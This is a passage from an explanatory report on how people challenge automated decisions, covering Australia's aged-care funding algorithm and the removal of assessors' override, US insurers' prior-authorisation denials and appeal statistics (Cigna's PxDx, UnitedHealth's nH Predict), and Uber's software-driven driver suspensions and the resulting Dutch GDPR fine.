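Ordinary appeals had problems too. Penalty letters did not adequately explain the reasons for the penalty, and the public information on how to seek a review was vague. The software also automatically suspended payments when someone in the Penalty Zone failed to complete a task, and the Ombudsman found that this undermined their ability to challenge the penalty. A person whose income has just stopped has a strong reason to do whatever the job agency asks, even if the agency is wrong. The Ombudsman suggested giving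 people five days to get back in touch or provide a valid reason before suspending their payment.

One check did catch many mistakes. When Services Australia assessed people who had collected five demerits, it found that many were unable to meet the requirements in their job plans, and it cleared their demerits. The assessment came too late to prevent the demerits, but it didn't require an appeal, so it reached people who might never have complained.

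The 964 may be a small part of the problem. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under the second section, citing a report in The Guardian that more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The consulting firm Deloitte completed a review in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the software's decisions were sound.

### How an assessor's answers become a funding level

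The Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older Australians stay in their own homes. It has eight levels of ongoing funding. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe how the Integrated Assessment Tool determines each person's funding level.

1. An assessor questions the older person and enters the answers. Where relevant, the assessor also uses some of 11 clinical tests, which cover matters such as memory, mobility and depression.
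2. The software looks at what the person is able to do.
3. It considers how well the person's needs are already being met.
4. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make someone's care more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and help. Regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data from earlier assessments, determine how much these factors count.
5. The software assigns one of the eight levels, directs the person to a separate programme for basic help, or finds them ineligible for ongoing home support.
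6. An official called an assessment delegate formally approves the result.

A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs help, which affects how long they wait.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that the order of these steps distorts the results. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower but need someone watching to do it safely. The software may treat him as independent and direct him towards a low level before it takes his dementia into account. His assessor can record the dementia accurately but cannot give it more weight.

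### How assessors lost the override

The health department tried out the tool's questions in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would operate alongside existing funding assessments. It called the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration in our review", and it did not examine whether the software would work well enough to replace that person. It also found that assessors made little use of the memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

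HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they would be able to apply their clinical judgement to the software's results. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' power to override the software. The change took effect when Support at Home began. The day before, the department issued a new manual that limited the override to short-term programmes and residential care. Assessors were not allowed to use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example.

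The function was still in the software, which would prompt the assessor for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any breaches with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. Those organisations have a lot to lose, because the contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. In Emerson's terms, the organisations depend on the department far more than on any one older person, so an assessor who sides with the older person could cause trouble for their employer.

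The loss of the override also weakened the older person's position in the assessment. Before, if they persuaded the assessor that the result was wrong, the assessor could change it. Now the assessor can still correct a wrong answer, but cannot change the result even if they agree that correct answers have led to too little care.

### What a review can change

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. If the assessment contains an error, a delegate can also request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

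The classification rules almost certainly bind reviewers as well. The Aged Care Act requires classification decisions to follow the criteria and methods in the rules, and the department interprets those rules as allowing only the ongoing level that the software assigns. In July 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to let assessment organisations refer difficult cases to the head of the department. It would have little need for a new law if the department's own reviewers could already depart from the software's result.

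Reviewers can only change the answers that go into the calculation. They can therefore act on just one of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues thought should persuade a lender, which is evidence that information about the person is wrong. The man with dementia might win by showing that the assessor had recorded his memory test incorrectly, but not by showing that the formula undervalues dementia or that every doctor who has treated him thinks he needs a higher level.

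Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of 541 review requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, so 59% of the requests decided on their merits succeeded. Another 215 people withdrew, and the department found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Some of those who withdrew may have got a better result through a new assessment, while others may have given up. The high success rate suggests that it is worth checking assessments for mistakes. Reviewers have to take the formula as given, so the rate is little guide to whether the formula itself is sound.

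People also have reasons to accept a level they think is too low. According to the Inspector-General, the median wait between applying for aged care and starting ongoing Support at Home services was 347 days. After waiting that long, people may find it hard to turn down even too little help. The alternatives are to pay privately, rely on family or move into residential care, which most people want to avoid. The Inspector-General heard from people who felt that the software's result left them no option but to move.

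### The case for consistency

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should get similar funding. Assessors work for many organisations across a large country, and if they used their own judgement, some would be more generous than others. An articulate person with a forceful daughter might get more than someone equally frail who dislikes making a fuss. A fixed formula protects the quieter person, as long as assessors record answers consistently.

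The budget is also limited, so an assessor who helps one person by raising their level may make someone else wait longer. The government plans to have 420,000 Support at Home places by mid-2027. If overrides raised the average cost of a place by 5%, the same budget would pay for only 400,000. About 100,000 people were already waiting for an ongoing place at the end of March 2026.

This is a serious argument, but it supports limiting overrides better than it supports banning them. Consistent decisions can also be inaccurate. If 100 people all need level 5, assessors using their own judgement might put 70 of them at level 5, 15 at level 4 and 15 at level 6. Software that put all 100 at level 4 would be perfectly consistent but wrong in all 100 cases.

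The savings are uncertain too. On the Inspector-General's figures, a year of residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person, compared with about A$30,000 for care at home. Moving people to a higher level of home care, at A$10,000 a year each, would pay for itself if it kept about one in nine of them out of residential care for that year. The true saving is probably smaller, because people in residential care tend to need more help than people at home. Even so, a formula that limits spending on home care could raise total spending.

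Critics have reasons to doubt the tool's accuracy. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that these errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. The other 43% would not necessarily get the wrong level, since assessors rarely need every test and a small error may not change the result. A bigger problem is the lack of studies on how well the assessments predict the services people later need.

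Some of the strongest objections come from people who worked on the system or advised the government. HelloCare reports that the consultant Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group behind the tool's design, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared it to Robodebt. The comparison fits the treatment of staff better than the calculation, because payslips could disprove the debts produced by Robodebt's income averaging, while no similar record shows how much home care someone needs.

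No one knows how often the tool is wrong. The Inspector-General relied largely on media reports and individual accounts, which do not show how common bad results are. An override would help to measure this. If assessors could change levels and had to give reasons, the department would soon learn whether they kept raising the levels of people with dementia, or whether a few organisations were raising everyone's. Without an override, an assessor who thinks a result is too low may be tempted to go back and describe the person as frailer than they are. That would make the results less consistent and corrupt the data the department needs to improve the formula.

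### Attempts to restore the override

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. Politicians from several parties also took up the issue. Senator Paul Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support. The government later created an urgent pathway for people with the disease. Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight.

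Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. On the same day, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced that the government would instead refer difficult cases to the head of the department. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of letting clinicians decide, and recommended giving them the power to override inappropriate results by the end of 2026.

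The Ombudsman published its findings on 26 October. As EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law still gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The investigation did not test whether the system's results were clinically correct. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower plan.

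The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may be why a Senate hearing was told, according to Aged Care Guide, that the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. The department had tested the questions on thousands of people, which is different from testing whether the final formula gives people enough care when nobody can correct it.

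The Ombudsman also warned that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. The official added that the published rules set out the first two layers of the calculation but not the regression equations in the third. The method was simple enough to check, so the tool was opaque because the department had decided not to publish those equations. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

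The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost the override. It may suit people with rare conditions that the formula handles badly, but dementia is common in old age. If the formula undervalues dementia, thousands of people could have the same problem without being exceptional. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the software sets levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported on 26 November that a parliamentary committee had also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms.

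### Proposals for general rules

The Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the health department had followed neither of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. These called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, public access to the algorithms and an audit body. Australia now has two proposals for general rules, a government plan from July 2026 and the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. The second is a private member's bill, and such bills seldom become law without government support.

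General rules would have to address different problems in these two systems. A right to have a person involved would not have protected the 964 job seekers, because an official took part in every decision. They needed someone to check the software against the law when the law changed. That check would not help the man with dementia, because the software that sets his level follows the rules as the department reads them. An explanation could help him find a wrong answer in his assessment, but he would need a reviewer with the legal power to depart from the formula in order to challenge it.

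The 2022 law that gave officials discretion over cancellations also required the head of the employment department to create a Digital Protections Framework, covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The law set no deadline. The department drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, then postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would match the government's future rules for all automated decisions. By August 2025, more than three years after Parliament had asked for it, the department had still not adopted the framework. The Ombudsman thought the department should have adopted one and revised it later if necessary.

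## Health insurance denials in the United States: who appeals and who wins

Reviewers in Australian aged care can correct an assessor's answers but must still follow the formula. American health insurers often reverse denials on appeal, but most patients never appeal.

Many refusals come before treatment. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval for certain scans, operations or nursing home stays, or the insurer will not pay. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Almost everyone in these private plans needs prior authorisation for some kinds of care.

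### Few appeals, many reversals

The health research organisation KFF analyses the figures that insurers have to disclose. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. That works out at about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 full or partial reversals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

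KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025. It also covers privately managed Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov. Insurers did not have to disclose how many refusals people appealed in 2025, so the appeal rate for marketplace plans comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers bills for care that patients had already received.

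| | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 12% | Not disclosed | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 14% | Not disclosed | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, non-urgent requests, 2025 | 18% | Not disclosed | 43% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network bills after care, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |

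The first two rows do not show that Medicare Advantage insurers became much stricter in a year, because the 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and KFF weighted them by members instead of requests. This gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which receives few requests per member and refuses a large share of them. Refusal rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both issued about 13 refusals for every 100 members.

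People appeal a far smaller share of denials in marketplace plans than the 11.5% they appeal in Medicare Advantage, but many marketplace denials give no one a reason to appeal. A quarter of the reasons marketplace insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% concerned whether the care was medically necessary.

In the 2025 figures, which allow a fairer comparison, Medicare Advantage patients win appeals more often than marketplace patients. One likely reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Inspectors at the federal health department have suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. Marketplace patients must request an outside review themselves, and did so after only about 4% of the appeals they lost. In a 2023 survey, only 34%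 of marketplace patients knew they had a right to this review. The patients and treatments also differ between the programmes, so automatic review may not explain the whole gap.

These figures cover every refusal, whether software, a nurse or a doctor made it. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers disclose how many requests they approve or refuse with the help of technology such as AI. The insurance broker NFP cites a Senate committee report that found claims software had contributed to a surge in refusals of care after a hospital stay, but the national appeal figures are not enough to confirm this.

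### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that Medicare Advantage insurers get 80% of their refusals wrong. But people choose which refusals to appeal, so the appealed cases are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 and the insurer reverses 80. The error rate depends mostly on the 900 denials that nobody appealed. If all 900 were correct, the insurer made 80 mistakes. If all 900 were wrong, it made 980:

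lowest error rate = 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%

highest error rate = (80 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 98%

The real 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage give almost the same range, from 9% to 98%. For marketplace bills, which are so rarely appealed, the range is 0.1% to 99.8%.

The true error rate probably lies well inside these limits, but it is hard to say where. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence, which would make the appealed denials wrong more often than the rest. If the other 900 were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, the insurer would have made 80 + 360 = 440 mistakes, an error rate of 44%. But some patients with excellent cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can.

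Even the limits depend on the assumption that appeals always reach the right answer. An insurer may be right to refuse a request that lacks a test result, and right to approve it once the doctor sends the result. It may also reject an appeal that should have succeeded.

Checking some of the unappealed denials would narrow the range. If independent doctors examined a random 100 of the 900 and found 20 mistakes, the best estimate would be 80 + 180 = 260 mistakes in all, or 26%. Without such a check, a high overturn rate mainly shows that appealing is worthwhile for patients with cases like those already appealed. It also shows that insurers reverse many refusals when challenged, and that they keep the savings from any similar refusals that go unchallenged.

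### PxDx: signing denials in batches

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, for more than a decade. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, citing internal documents and former employees. Cigna keeps a list of the conditions for which it accepts each test or procedure. When a claim arrives, software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If they do not match, the claim goes into a batch of denials for a company doctor to sign. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

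The system made it profitable to refuse small bills. Having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so examining each claim by hand would probably have cost more than it saved. Robodebt's letters similarly made it profitable to pursue small discrepancies in welfare records.

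Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, it could have paid everyone who appealed over the nerve test and still kept about 95% of the savings. The patients who later sued put the share at roughly 0.2%, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Appealing a bill of a few hundred dollars can easily take more effort than the patient's expected gain is worth.

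Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had found the deficiency through that test. He then appealed to an independent reviewer, who ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up payment, and that the system never stops anyone from getting care because the review happens afterwards. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors see the diagnosis, the procedure, the relevant policy and other basic information. It adds that denial letters explain the reason and how to appeal, and that most of its contracts prevent doctors in its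 network from billing patients for the unpaid amount.

Cigna's best argument is that a denial can be correct even if nobody spent long on it. If a plan does not cover a test for a certain condition, a doctor who reads the whole file may reach the same result as the software. The court partly agreed with Cigna in March 2025, dismissing the main claim for benefits because the patients could not point to any plan terms that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. It let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and broken California's unfair competition law.

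The case is still at an early stage. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that their written arguments about whether it can become a class action finish in March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict: forecasting how long a patient needs care

Older people often need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long each patient will need this care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that goal applied to each stay, staff would have less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day prediction. UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide.

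The families of two patients who died sued the company in 2023, and others have since joined them. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that they allege UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions, and that patients had to pay up to $70,000 for further care. If the first allegation is true, these employees had little more freedom than Australia's aged care assessors.

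According to Zachary's *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Potter (2026) points out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that social media posts have turned this into a "90% error rate". That reading has the same selection problem, because the figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. If patients had appealed one denial in ten, the error rate across all denials could be anything from 9% to 99%.

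UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all the allegations. A judge had dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, but Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the plaintiffs can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with them and its duty of good faith. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven requests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A patient appealing a single denial is unlikely to obtain such documents.

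The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) had not approved a class action by September 2026, when it gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to present their experts. Both insurers also argue that patients who never completed the appeal process may have no right to sue. If courts accept this argument, low appeal rates will protect insurers further, because patients who do not appeal will give up their refund and perhaps their place in a class action.

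### When the patient must pay or leave

Van Terheyden had already had his test, so the seven-month wait was inconvenient but did not affect his treatment. A patient in a nursing home has to decide at once whether to stay. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth, entered a hospital in Wisconsin in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle. UnitedHealth later stopped covering his care. The company confirms that it received appeals on his behalf and did not cover the care he had after the denial.

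Suppose, with invented figures, that a nursing home costs $400 a day and an appeal takes 20 days. A patient who stays until the decision has to pay $8,000. With an 80% chance of getting that back, the appeal is worth $6,400 on average, far more than the trouble of making it. But the patient must have the $8,000 and risk losing it, so someone without savings has to go home, even with a strong case.

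If the patient goes home, the insurer saves money even if it loses the appeal, because it has to pay only for care the patient received. A later victory may also come too late to help someone who needed those 20 days to learn to walk again. Delay therefore gives the insurer power even when its denial is wrong. Patients who expect to lose their cover may agree to leave early, and then no denial appears in the statistics. If the insurer had to keep paying until the appeal was over, it would have a reason to decide quickly.

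Insurers usually make first decisions quickly. The median for non-urgent requests was about one day in 2025, and the limit in Medicare Advantage fell from 14 days to seven in 2026. Faster decisions help patients whose requests are approved, but patients who are denied only start the wait for an appeal sooner.

### Doctors' signatures and contractors' pay

The patients suing Cigna say California's Health and Safety Code requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, so the dispute is about how much a doctor must do before signing. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that the state's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and he doubted that a review lasting seconds could meet that standard.

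The federal government is extending prior authorisation to more of traditional Medicare, which pays for care directly and has rarely required approval in advance. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, estimates that 25% of all health spending is waste. Requiring prior authorisation for non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years, which is some evidence that it can reduce waste. CMS's new trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in six states on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including nerve stimulator implants and skin substitutes for wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use these services.

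Six technology companies review the requests, and their pay depends on a percentage of the savings, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*, by the law firm Parsons Behle, warns that this could encourage the companies to refuse necessary care. A human clinician must review every denial, and the usual Medicare appeals are available. CMS can also reduce a company's pay for inaccurate or late decisions, or remove it from the trial.

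Those penalties outweigh the incentive to refuse only if CMS finds enough of the mistakes. Suppose a company earns 10% of savings, or $500 for refusing a $5,000 implant, and CMS deducts $2,000 for each wrongful refusal it discovers. The company would lose money on wrongful refusals only if CMS discovered more than a quarter of them. Appeals alone are unlikely to reveal that many. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of refusals were overturned. CMS could find many more mistakes by checking a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

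## Uber: drivers suspended and paid by software

An Uber driver who disputes a suspension goes without income from driving in the meantime, much as a patient who appeals against a refusal of rehabilitation has to pay for care or go without it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving suspensions, and some permanent removals, entirely to software. Uber denies part of this and has appealed. Software also sets what drivers earn from each trip, and we can learn more about their bargaining power from studies of their conversations and pay than from the fine.

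### What Article 22 prohibits

The fine rests mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess someone, for example to predict how reliable they are. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that a company may still score and remove its drivers. The prohibition applies only when software decides alone and the consequences are serious, such as a loss of earnings.

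A provider may nevertheless automate a serious decision in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

People still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision when a provider relies on a contract or consent. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

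These exceptions are of limited use to a ride-hailing company. The automated suspension itself has to be necessary for the driver's contract, which is hard to show if an employee could have reviewed the trip first. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing means losing the work.

Unless an exception applies, a person has to consider the case before the driver loses any income. Under an exception, human review may come only after the driver has objected, and by then a short suspension may already be over. Article 13 also requires companies to tell people that such automated decisions exist, roughly how they work and what they could lead to.

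### A complaint by 171 drivers

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. It acted for 171 Uber drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch data protection authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and examined the company's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

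Uber's software monitored people's driving and their passenger ratings, and suspended accounts for suspected fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of behavior that could raise suspicion: taking unnecessary detours to increase the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension, and the authority found that the software permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

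Software can detect that a driver took a longer route, but it may have no record that the police had closed the usual one. When few drivers are dishonest, even a low error rate can mean that most suspended drivers are honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 drivers are committing fraud and the software catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest drivers, another 198 people are suspended, and more than two-thirds of the 288 suspended drivers have done nothing wrong. An employee who checked these cases before anyone was suspended could clear many of the honest drivers, and would have to review fewer than 3% of all drivers.

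The GDPR limits such fines to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The authority imposed a little under half of that.

### Uber's reply and appeal

Uber disputes the most serious finding, saying that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it added that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The authority agrees that the practices have stopped.

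Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying the practices affected only a small number of drivers. It says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total.

Uber has a point that the authority calculated the fine from turnover, which has little to do with how many drivers lost work. But a fine that matched the drivers' losses would have been trivial for Uber. If the 126 drivers had lost €10,000 each, the total would have been €1.26 million, or about 15 minutes of Uber's 2025 turnover.

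The drivers receive none of the fine, which goes to the Dutch state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to claim compensation. The European Data Protection Board reported that, as of 8 October 2026, Uber had appealed and no court had made a final decision. PPC Land reports that Uber is also still contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that resulted from the same French complaint. Six years after the drivers complained, regulators have imposed about €1.1 billion in fines, none of which is final.

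### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that other drivers, most of them from Britain, had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the evidence, and a lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

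The court also ordered Uber to tell drivers how it matched them with passengers and set fares, and Ola to tell drivers how it estimated the probability that they were committing fraud. The companies had argued that they needed to protect trade secrets, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold the main factors behind a decision.

These rulings dealt with a harder situation than the 2026 fine. The Dutch authority found that nobody had reviewed the decisions, whereas the court had to judge whether Uber's reviewers had made any difference. The court also put the burden of proof on Uber, the only party that knew what its reviewers had done.

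### Why a suspended driver has little leverage

A suspension stops a driver's income from Uber at once, but the driver still has to pay costs such as car payments and insurance. Ratings do not transfer to other platforms, so a driver with years of good ratings on Uber starts elsewhere as a newcomer.

In an invented example, a suspended driver has €1,500 in savings and spends €750 a week on the car, rent and food. The savings last two weeks if Uber was the driver's only source of income, and more than four if the driver can earn €400 a week through another app. A driver with that other income can afford to wait for a proper hearing, while one without it may have to accept whatever Uber offers, or sell the car and find other work.

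Uber can wait much longer than a suspended driver can. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied 258 Uber drivers in the UK and found that in most months since 2023 they had spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. With so many drivers waiting, Uber can usually give a suspended driver's trips to someone else.

If a suspension lasts three days and an appeal takes a week, winning the appeal cannot restore the lost work. Unless Uber pays compensation, the driver gains nothing from winning except perhaps a cleaner record. Uber replied that most fraud suspensions were brief, which reduces the harm to each driver but also gives drivers less reason to challenge a mistake.

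The possibility of losing work can also affect drivers whom Uber has never suspended. In a workshop that Binns and colleagues held, one driver described rejecting two trips, receiving no more offers and wondering whether the system was ignoring drivers who refused. The driver felt pressure to accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not". Drivers could not check whether Uber's software worked this way, so refusing a badly paid trip seemed risky.

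### What drivers discussed as Lyft grew

If drivers keep quiet because they cannot afford to lose their Uber accounts, they should speak up more where a rival offers plenty of work. Carlson, Yeaton and Meier tested this idea in *(Partial) Exit and Voice in the Labor Market*, which covers 59 American cities where Lyft, Uber's main competitor there, gained customers at different times between 2014 and 2018.

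Carlson and colleagues argue that the effect of having an alternative on whether people complain depends on whether complaining is dangerous. A common reading of Hirschman's theory predicts that people who can easily leave will complain less, because they have less need to. An airline passenger can complain without fear, so a better airline mostly gives the passenger a reason to switch. But a driver who thinks that Uber might close the account of anyone who causes trouble has a reason to stay silent, and that reason weakens when Lyft can replace some of the lost income. Drivers can also move only half of their hours to Lyft, in which case they still earn money from Uber and benefit if it improves its terms.

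The researchers collected 681,669 posts by 15,489 users of uberpeople.net, the largest online forum for ride-hailing drivers. They estimated Lyft's market share in each city every month from the card payments of about four million consumers. They compared each month's posts with Lyft's share the previous month. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affected every city at once, so the results come from cities where Lyft's share grew more than elsewhere.

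When Lyft's share rose by 10 percentage points, each active user wrote about 3.6 more posts the following month, roughly a quarter more than before. Among the forum's 12 largest sections, only those about Lyft and advocacy grew significantly after allowing for how much people were posting overall. A 30-point rise in Lyft's share went with one extra monthly post for every three users in the Lyft section and one for every nine in the advocacy section.

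The words in those posts fit the theory. In the Lyft section, drivers wrote more about contracts, profile photos and working hours, which suggests they were signing up. In the advocacy section, they wrote more about employee status, strikes and unions. A 20-point rise in Lyft's share was also associated with about one fewer mention of "fired" or "deactivated" per city each month, a fall of 27%.

This is good evidence that alternatives affect what drivers are willing to discuss. But talking about a strike is much easier than holding one, and the study did not measure whether drivers organised successfully or got better pay. People who post on a drivers' forum are probably more committed to the work than those who drive occasionally. Drivers may also have mentioned deactivation less because Uber was closing fewer accounts, not because they feared it less.

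The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Drivers who are angry with Uber might move to Lyft and help it win customers. The researchers reply that passengers mostly determine market share, and that the results hold when they compare posts with Lyft's share two or three months earlier. That makes reverse causation less likely, but a local dispute with Uber could still have both driven away passengers and started talk of a strike. The evidence on individual topics is weaker than the evidence on whole sections, because the researchers searched 175 topics and some would have seemed to grow by chance.

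If the theory is right, a fraud marker that Lyft could also see would remove most of the protection Lyft gives drivers, however many passengers Lyft had.

### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

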